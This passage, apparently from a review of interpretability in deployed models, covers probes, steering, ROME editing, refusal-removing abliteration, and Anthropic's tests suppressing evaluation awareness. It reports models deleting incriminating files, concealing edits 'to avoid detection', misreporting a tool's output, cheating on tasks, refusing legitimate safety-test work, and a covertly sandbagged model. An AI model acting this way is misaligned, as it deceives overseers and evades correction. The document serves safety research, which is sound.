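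Goodfire highlights a comparison in which the SAE probe detected personal data with an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model scored only 51% when the researchers prompted it to find the data. This shows that the activations held information that was missing from the model's answers. But the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model hadn't, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer needs to look inside the model.

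A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same task. It found as many items of personal data as the SAE probe when only exact boundaries counted, and more when partial matches also counted. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company can add new probes later at almost no cost, without retraining a model and risking its performance on existing tasks.

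The SAE probe was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than large language models with similar accuracy. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for potential customers, gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Both pages confirm that Rakuten deployed the filter on its agent platform, so this is another deployed change. Neither page reports how much personal data still got through after deployment.

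### Whether a probe shows understanding

One objection to all three cases is that a probe is an ordinary classifier with unusual inputs. Engineers collect labelled examples, fit a model to them and keep the version with the fewest errors, as they would for a spam filter. The work on Gemini fits this description well. A program wrote some of the probe designs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They used the probes' error rates to measure the failure on long prompts. Nobody needed to know what a probe's direction represented, or whether Gemini used it to answer.

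This objection is largely right about understanding, but the cases are still relevant to engineering. The insight behind an action, in Orgad and colleagues' sense, can be modest. In these cases, the insight is that a model's activations already contain enough information to separate most attacks from ordinary requests. Google and Anthropic acted on it by building safeguards that depend on activations. A text classifier could do the same job, and often does it slightly better, so behavioural evidence is enough to detect misuse. It is less clear that behavioural evidence is enough to screen every request at a price a company will accept.

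In its announcement, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that attackers can manipulate Claude's output much more easily than its internal activations, which it compares to "gut intuitions". It gives no measurement of this. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

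Some evidence suggests that the probe contributes information of its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked attempted attacks by each classifier's score and found that the probe's ranking was less similar to the Haiku classifier's than the rankings of two separate classifiers were to each other. This explains why combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked so well. But both separate classifiers were language models fine-tuned in the same way, and the probe used a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference could come from the method or the model's size.

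A direct test would be to run the same kind of probe on another model of similar size that reads the same conversations but doesn't answer them. If that probe did equally well, the useful information would be about the text, which any large model represents in detail, rather than what the guarded model was going to do. The papers on Gemini and Claude don't report such a test. Rakuten's filter already probes a separate model, since Llama 3.1 only reads the messages and another model answers them.

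## Steering and editing models after training

The probes that screen requests for Gemini and Claude read activations without changing them. Developers can also alter a finished model, either by steering its activations while it runs or by editing its weights. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which it had amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The company held that feature at a fixed high value:

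h′ = h + (c − z) · d

Here z is the feature's own activation at a token, c is the value that replaces it, and d is the feature's direction.

In one example from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a user asked how to spend $10 and the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In another, it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic points out that it neither instructed the model to behave this way nor trained it on new examples, and calls the change "precise" and "surgical". The change to the activations was precise, but it made the model mention the bridge in most replies, whether or not it was relevant.

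The steered model was available on Claude's website for 24 hours. It counts as a research demonstration, which is how Anthropic described it. The steering didn't fix a fault in the model, and a system prompt could have produced a similar obsession.

### The hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5

Two years later, steering vectors appeared in Anthropic's plans for a commercial model. The system card for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, described a new safeguard against requests for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would covertly limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains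 a small number of weights, often added to the model for the purpose. Anthropic estimated that this covert restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. When a request looked like misuse in cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, a weaker model would answer and the user would be told.

The passage doesn't establish that a steering vector ever ran. It lists steering as one of three example methods, and only steering acts directly on activations. Anthropic replaced the passage two days after the release. The revised card confirms that the first version launched and that it "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but doesn't name the method. The restriction could have been just extra text in the prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Fable 5 had been silently defaulting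 to a less capable model, but the original passage had ruled that out.

According to the revised card, early prototypes of the safeguard made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, in a way that resembled answer thrashing. A change to activations or weights seems more likely to cause this than an added instruction. But the evidence is indirect, and the launched version may have used a different method from the prototypes.

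Anthropic treated these failures as possible distress and monitored later versions with internal probes as well as outward signs. It reports that the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress. This monitoring is an assessment input because it informed a judgement about the safeguard. We can't count the restriction as a confirmed deployed change without knowing the method used. Anthropic also published no measurement of how much worse Fable 5 became at the tasks the restriction was meant to hinder.

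### Objections to secrecy and to the restriction

Protests began within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API receive a reason for each refusal.

Much of the anger was about secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable without telling its user, Understanding AI reports. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points to a conflict with Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The constitution tells Claude to make clear any way in which it is failing to help, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Anthropic had trained the model to be open about such failures, then made the service around it conceal them.

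Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Making the restriction visible did not settle this complaint. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

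Both complaints are about hiding the change from users, rather than about steering itself. A hidden instruction in the prompt would have misled users just as much, and disclosing the steering vector would have avoided the problem. Forethought also raises the concern that a company can quickly switch on a hidden change for a small group of users, which outsiders would struggle to detect. This concern applies equally to steering and hidden prompts.

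In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust. The company says an invisible safeguard can be narrower and raise few false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts this reasoning but argues that secrecy does more damage than it prevents. It contends that users who fear sabotage on 3% of queries are worse off than users who see an open downgrade on 0.3%.

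The replacement uses a classifier and a second model instead of steering, but it raises more false alarms. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one user describes being downgraded while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint.

### How ROME edits one fact

Steering works only while a developer keeps applying it, whereas an edit to the weights is permanent. The best-known method for editing a fact is ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts, using a method called causal tracing:

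1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", record every activation, and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation from the original run, at one token and one layer. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Do the same for every token and layer.

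Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15 of 48 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

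ROME treats one of these layers as a memory, following the description by Geva and colleagues. The layer's second weight matrix W receives a key k, which represents the subject, and returns a value Wk, which carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers computed the subject's key k\* by averaging over several contexts. They then searched for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

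W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

C records how keys vary across ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb other keys as little as possible. The added matrix has rank one because it is one column multiplied by one row.

The edit may also move other subjects partway to Paris if their keys resemble the Space Needle's. For example, if C is the identity matrix and the Space Needle's key, k\*, is (1, 0), that key receives the whole change, a key of (0, 1) receives none, and a key of (0.3, 0.95) receives 30% of it.

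Meng and colleagues tested thousands of false facts, one at a time, in GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, and how often it kept the right answer for related subjects, such as other places in Seattle.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrased | Right answer kept for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
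| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but damaged many related ones, while ROME left most of those intact. This looked like a clear case of research on a model's internals leading to a better editing method, because tracing had apparently shown the researchers where to edit.

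### Where tracing points and where edits work

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where restoring activations has the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 by tracing facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, editing each fact at different layers, and comparing the tracing and editing results.

The tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact barely improved the prediction. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing showed little effect. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the original answer despite the noise. The second goal closely matches what tracing measures, but tracing still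 explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Tracing finds activations that are enough to restore an answer, while an edit only has to insert a signal strong enough to change it. An edit can do that at many layers because each layer adds its result to a running sum. Hase and colleagues tested the choice of layer, so their result doesn't undermine the finding that the subject's last token is important.

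ROME can therefore work even though the original reason for choosing its layer was wrong or irrelevant. A developer could choose the layer with a behavioural test, by trying several and measuring the edited model's answers. The idea of a feed-forward layer as a memory with keys and values still shaped the method, and the experiment by Hase and colleagues did not test whether that idea was necessary.

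### Repeated edits

A provider that corrected facts this way would need to make many edits to the same model. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues applied ROME edits one after another and found that the model gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, then suddenly collapsed. Yang and colleagues found that even one edit could sometimes ruin a model.

Part of the problem was that ROME's original code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and a key from a single context in others. When Gupta and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the sudden collapses disappeared, but long sequences of edits still reduced performance. Other methods handle more facts. MEMIT, by the same group as ROME, spreads thousands of edits over several layers at once. AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts each change to directions that have little effect on a sample of knowledge the developer wants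 to keep.

Tests of model editing may have made it look better than it is. Many gave the model part of the correct answer while it was responding. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested edited models without this help, and average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods they tested mostly failed.

No major provider has announced that it shipped a model with a factual edit of this kind. Retraining, or giving the model a search tool, corrects many facts at once with less risk. The best-known public release of an edited model was a warning by the security company Mithril Security, which used ROME in 2023 to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name that imitated the original developer's. The edit hardly changed the model's scores on a standard benchmark,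 so a user who relied on such scores would not have noticed it.

Edits that remove a behaviour are more common. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations of open chat models largely controls whether they refuse harmful requests, and that projecting it out of the weights stops most refusals. Hobbyists have since released many open models with this edit, which they call abliteration. These count here as deployed changes because people altered released models based on a finding about their activations. The edit also weakens a safeguard, which ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can do too.

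### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Editing can also remove something that a model shouldn't use. In 2024, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They chose training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender.

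To repair it, they used a method called SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature affects the classifier's decision, and keep the important ones. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, many of them because they concerned gender.
3. Set those features to zero.
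4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

They then tested the classifier on biographies that included female professors and male nurses in equal proportion. Gender accuracy is how often the predictions match what gender alone would suggest, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
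|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT, which removes selected features from a classifier, did better than the concept bottleneck, an earlier approach that makes the classifier decide from a list of concepts chosen in advance. After retraining, the SHIFT classifier matched one trained on balanced data. Removing random features had no effect, so the improvement depended on which features the researchers removed.

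In this research demonstration, the repair followed unusually directly from the finding. SHIFT's practical value depends on balanced data being unavailable. A developer who suspected that a model was relying on gender could collect biographies of female professors and male nurses, or delete names and pronouns from the text. SHIFT is more useful when nobody suspects the cue, because a person could notice it while reading the features. The experiment doesn't test that case, since the researchers had planted the cue themselves.

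### Steering compared with prompting

An instruction in the prompt is usually the simplest alternative to steering. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared the two in AxBench, a benchmark built on two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave every answer a score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

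score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question gets a 0.

| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
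| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompting worked best. SAE features, the kind of direction behind Golden Gate Claude, did much worse than a simple difference of averages. LoReFT blurs the line between fine-tuning and steering because it trains a small intervention on the activations. The table shows that directions trained for the task work much better than directions researchers find in the model.

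Later work has narrowed the gap. Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that AxBench had chosen its SAE features badly, because a feature that is active when a text mentions a concept often has little effect on what the model writes. When they chose features by their effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with some trained methods. Wu and colleagues developed a better way to train steering vectors. The new vectors came closer to matching prompting at adding a concept, and when used to suppress a concept, they resisted attacks that made a prompted model ignore its instructions.

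That resistance is a better argument for steering than the benchmark scores, because a user's messages can persuade a model to ignore an instruction but can't change a steering vector. It matters most when the user and developer want opposite things, as with a safeguard. For most other purposes, AxBench suggests that a developer should try a prompt first.

### Keeping a model near its assistant persona

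Long conversations can gradually pull a model away from its usual character. Together with researchers at Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in character. They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the average of the roles from the model's ordinary activations:

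a = mean(h_default) − mean(h_role)

The direction a is the assistant axis. It closely resembles the main way the roles differ from one another, with evaluators and consultants near the assistant end and bards and ghosts at the other. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

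Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about a model's own nature pushed them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted steadily away from that end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has drifted too far:

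h′ = h + max(0, τ − v · h) · v

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading the developer allows. If τ is 5 and the current reading is 3, capping adds 2, but it leaves a reading of 8 unchanged. Golden Gate Claude had no such condition, so its feature stayed high in every conversation. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers, including under jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, without making the models less capable. This was a research demonstration on other companies' open models, and Anthropic hasn't reported using capping in Claude.

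The threshold depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a separate axis from Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two independent English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. Noise explains only part of the difference, since two Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886.

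Capping depends more on the position of the model's ordinary state than on the direction of the axis. That state was above the English threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would shift the model even when it was behaving normally, and the shift would be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this would affect the answers.

They tested steering in nine languages, using a jailbreak that tells the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. Steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%. A language's own axis worked little better than the English one, with statistically significant gains of at most about two percentage points. A developer could therefore probably reuse the English axis in other languages, but would need to set the threshold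 separately for each.

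## Internal evidence in decisions to release a model

Steering can also help a developer test a model before release. Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation, such as one where a company is about to replace it, and record what it does. If the model recognises that the situation is invented, its good behaviour may not carry over to real ones. Anthropic has therefore steered its models to suppress this recognition and rerun the tests.

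### Why suspicion weakens a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contrasts this with crash tests, since a car behaves the same whether or not the crash is staged. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic had another AI model play out hundreds of test scenarios with it. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because the scenario seemed suspicious. For example, when a simulated user kept reversing its political opinions, the model replied, "I think you're testing me".

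Two outside groups saw the same tendency. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more honest when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

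A developer could discard every run in which the model mentions a test and count only the others, but this works only if the model always writes down its suspicions. Otherwise, some of the remaining runs may be unreliable too, and reading the transcripts won't show which ones.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To look for unspoken suspicion, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Sonnet 4.5 and compared an early post-training version with the final one. Some of the tests were "honeypots", which give the model an opportunity for serious misconduct, such as deleting evidence. On these prompts, features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among the ten whose activity increased most between the two versions. The researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the increase couldn't simply reflect suspicions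 it had already written down.

A second comparison used only the scores that two versions of the model gave to each possible next token:

z′ = z_new + α (z_new − z_old)

Here z_new and z_old are the scores from the newer and older versions, and α sets how much to exaggerate the difference. Suppose a reply can continue in only two ways, one of which mentions a test. If the older version gives that continuation a probability of 0.7% and the newer version gives it 4.7%, setting α to 1 raises the probability to about 26%. Exaggerating the difference made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more often and earlier in its replies, which suggests that a developer with the output scores of both versions can find signs of unspoken suspicion without reading activations.

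Neither comparison shows whether the suspicion changed what the model did. To find out, the researchers made contrastive vectors, which are steering vectors built from two opposed prompts. One prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation", and the other as having a conversation with a user. While the model took the tests, the researchers subtracted the resulting vector from its activations, which pushed them away from "testing" and towards "conversation".

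The researchers tried four such vectors and ten SAE features related to fiction or fakery. The table gives the results for three sets of tests.

| Test | Runs that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
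| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the increase there was not just a result of disturbing the model. The sabotage result is weaker because a single action in 50 prompts amounts to 2%.

In one honeypot, the model could delete files that would expose its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When steering suppressed "testing", it deleted the files, which suggests that unspoken suspicion of a test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning it would normally write before such a step, so the steering may simply have impaired its judgement. Anthropic also acknowledges that some vectors may combine suspicion of a test with good behaviour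 in general.

In longer conversations, suppressing evaluation awareness mostly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions and did not reveal hidden goals. Even under the most effective suppression, the final model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did without steering. The comparison favored the older models, which kept any suspicion they had that they were being tested. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, and released the model. This case is an assessment input because the experiments informed Anthropic's estimate of the risk, but no change to Sonnet 4.5 was recorded.

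### Training scenarios left out of Claude Opus 4.5

The results did affect the training of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. In that model's system card, from November 2025, Anthropic reports removing parts of the training process that it suspected of making evaluation awareness worse. For example, Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios that closely resembled the honeypot tests researchers used on it, and Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on such scenarios. Opus 4.5's training included requests from users who could solve a problem by acting unethically, and the model learned to reason about how to respond.

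Anthropic only removed training material and did not penalise Opus 4.5 for mentioning tests. A penalty might have trained the model not to mention when it suspected a test, which would have made those suspicions harder to detect.

This change was deployed, but internal evidence was only part of the reason for it. Anthropic cites the model's stated suspicions, the growth of the related features and the suppression experiments together, without saying which led to which removal. Sonnet 4.5's outputs had already revealed the problem, and reading the training and test scenarios would have been enough to notice that they overlapped. The internal evidence also indicated that suspicion probably affected behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. This made the problem more serious and ruled out the simple remedy of discarding the runs in which the model voiced suspicion.

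The removals had mixed results. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic suspects that training the model to think about the motives behind a prompt also encouraged it to consider whether the prompt was a test.

Suppressing evaluation awareness made Opus 4.5 behave only slightly worse, and only in some settings. Random features sometimes had similar effects. Anthropic infers from this that evaluation awareness influenced Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic used somewhat different vectors and tests for the two models, so the conclusion that the removals were partly effective rests on a loose comparison.

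The researchers also found a way to reveal Opus 4.5's unspoken suspicion of being tested from text alone, by having it write the user's next message. In scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or sabotage, the model, writing as the user, sometimes stated that this was a test, and in rare cases supplied instructions for grading the transcript. Testers can use this method without access to the model's activations, as long as they can have it generate text in the user's turn.

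Anthropic left the full results of its blackmail, murder and financial crime scenarios out of the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's output often identified them as tests. Anthropic expected that the model also suspected a test in runs where its output didn't mention one, and did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

### Contrastive vectors in Claude Opus 4.6

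Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, mentioned tests much less often in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, but was better at recognising them when asked. The table gives the institute's figures, which Anthropic published in the model's system card.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
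| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second measure. A developer who relied on the model's stated suspicions of being tested would have concluded that the problem was disappearing. In other scenarios, however, Apollo saw so many explicit references to testing in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little without developing new experiments, so it provided no formal assessment.

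Anthropic repeated its suppression experiments with four contrastive vectors. Two contrasted varied instructions that indicated a test with ones that did not, measured at different points in the prompt. The third contrasted testing with conversation, and the fourth contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average activation size in the middle layer. Much stronger steering made the model produce garbled or strange text. For the random controls, they used pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

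Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a clear effect in the automated audits; the other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. With that vector suppressed, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Helping users with misuse and obeying harmful instructions from a developer increased most, while self-preservation and deceiving users unprompted increased less. The overall rate of misbehaviour rose above that of Opus 4.5 without steering but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5.

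On the remaining tests, suppression changed almost nothing:

- The model almost never committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.
- It continued to resist instructions to mislead users and rarely flattered them.
- It scored no higher on questions about laboratory biology, so there was no sign that it had been hiding its abilities.

Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in ordinary tests. Alternatively, checking whether a message is a test may be one way the model recognises misuse, and this check would still help it do so in real conversations. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because suppressing the vector would increase misuse in both cases.

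Another weakness of the blackmail result is that the model may have refrained partly because it still represented the scenario as a test. Suppression nearly stopped the model from saying that it suspected a test, but unspoken suspicion remained fairly common. To measure unspoken suspicion, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each run, and counted the run as aware if any description referred to a test.

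The rule is also generous, because it flags a run if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If 2% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag 64% of runs from those mistakes alone. The drop after suppression is therefore more informative than the share of runs flagged.

In the card's abstract, Anthropic acknowledges increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but writes that none "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". This statement covers only increases in misaligned behaviour, so other findings may have mattered. The suppression experiments count only as an assessment input, since Anthropic reports no change to the model or its release because of them.

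### Telling mistakes from deception

Internal evidence can also help researchers investigate a model's motives. Automated audits of Opus 4.6 showed that when a tool returned a surprising result, the model sometimes reported the result it expected instead. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 claimed that the tool had returned 491. Researchers found active SAE features related to bugs and deception, and investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

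An attribution graph suggested that the model gave the false report because it used the wrong source, not because it planned to mislead. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, one mechanism drew on the tool's output and promoted a number ending in 92, while another drew on the earlier calculation and promoted one ending in 91. The second mechanism had the stronger effect, so the model reported 491.

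The graph shows how the wrong number got into the reply, but it doesn't fully rule out deception. Features for deception and false information became active after the model wrote "491", and one NLA description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the misreport began with the earlier calculation, and that the model then recognised it as misleading.

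The right repair depends on the cause, because a model that ignores its tools needs practice in reading their results, while one that sets out to deceive has a more serious fault. Anthropic reports no repair based on the graph, so this too is evidence used to assess the model. A behavioural test could have checked the explanation by using problems too hard for the model to solve before calling the tool. Misreports should be rarer on those problems if the earlier calculation was responsible. The case also shows the risk of relying on features alone, since they had suggested deception.

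Researchers also wondered whether Opus 4.6 was hiding its real reason for refusing a request. They had asked it to help make safety tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognise them. It refused on the grounds that this would undermine the tests, although the purpose was to improve them. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the prompt, and no new features for concealment became active where it gave its reason. The model therefore seems to have misunderstood the request. However, the absence of a feature is weak evidence, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not have learned a feature for every kind of concealment.

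An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, found a way to edit files without permission and wrote code that would delete itself after running. According to a comment in the code, this would keep later file comparisons clean. Internal evidence made that innocent explanation less plausible. The NLA description of the step was "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active nearby. Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times to address reckless actions and cover-ups, but it had discovered the incidents by observing the model's behavior in testing and internal use.

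### Monitoring features during training

Evaluation awareness can also point to faults in training. While training Opus 4.6, researchers monitored features related to it and found them active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some were long, emotional conversations meant to teach the model not to get carried away with a user. In others, the model had to use a database that nobody had set up, or prove a theorem it believed was false.

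Anthropic notes that these suspicions usually appeared in the model's text. A search of the transcripts for words such as "test" would probably have found most of the same scenarios. Anthropic doesn't report changing any of these scenarios because of the features.

With Mythos Preview, it used this kind of monitoring on a larger scale:

1. Find SAE features for a list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress.
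2. Sample transcripts from training, and flag those in which a feature's highest activation is in the top 1% relative to a comparison set.
3. Use Claude to group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups in which the model is only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. Have researchers read the most concerning groups.

One flagged task required the model to delete files, but the training scenario mistakenly provided no tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it was considering emptying them, a feature for guilt and shame became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. A reviewer who checked only whether the task was complete would have had no reason to look at this transcript.

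Anthropic writes that it "sometimes mitigated training issues" that the monitoring revealed, and that it never used the features as a training signal. Mythos Preview went to outside partners, so the model they received probably included these fixes. But Anthropic doesn't identify any of the fixes, so nobody outside the company can check what changed or whether it helped.

The tools were less useful for explaining why unwanted behaviour had increased. Compared with the pretrained model, Mythos Preview was more likely to cheat on tasks and to do more than it should. Researchers found it hard to trace these changes to particular features. They could sometimes trace the behaviour to training data by searching for phrases or commands the model had used. This search needed only text, like the language check that could have found Claude's mismatched prompts and replies.

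### Private suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured unspoken evaluation awareness across its main set of behavioural tests. Researchers first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied an NLA to the token just before each of the model's replies and had a language model judge whether the NLA's description referred to a test.

Of these replies, 83.0% showed no evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. Anthropic highlights a higher figure, about 29%, which appears to be the share of conversations, not replies, with signs of unspoken awareness. The two figures are compatible because a conversation contains several replies, any of which could show awareness. If each reply had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-reply conversations would include at least one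 such reply.

As a control, the researchers examined 465 real coding sessions with about 2,700 replies. The NLA found unspoken suspicion of being tested in only seven replies, or 0.3%. Coding sessions are less dramatic than safety tests, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake. The researchers also built a simple probe for evaluation awareness, but its readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with the NLA's, so they give limited support to the 29% figure.

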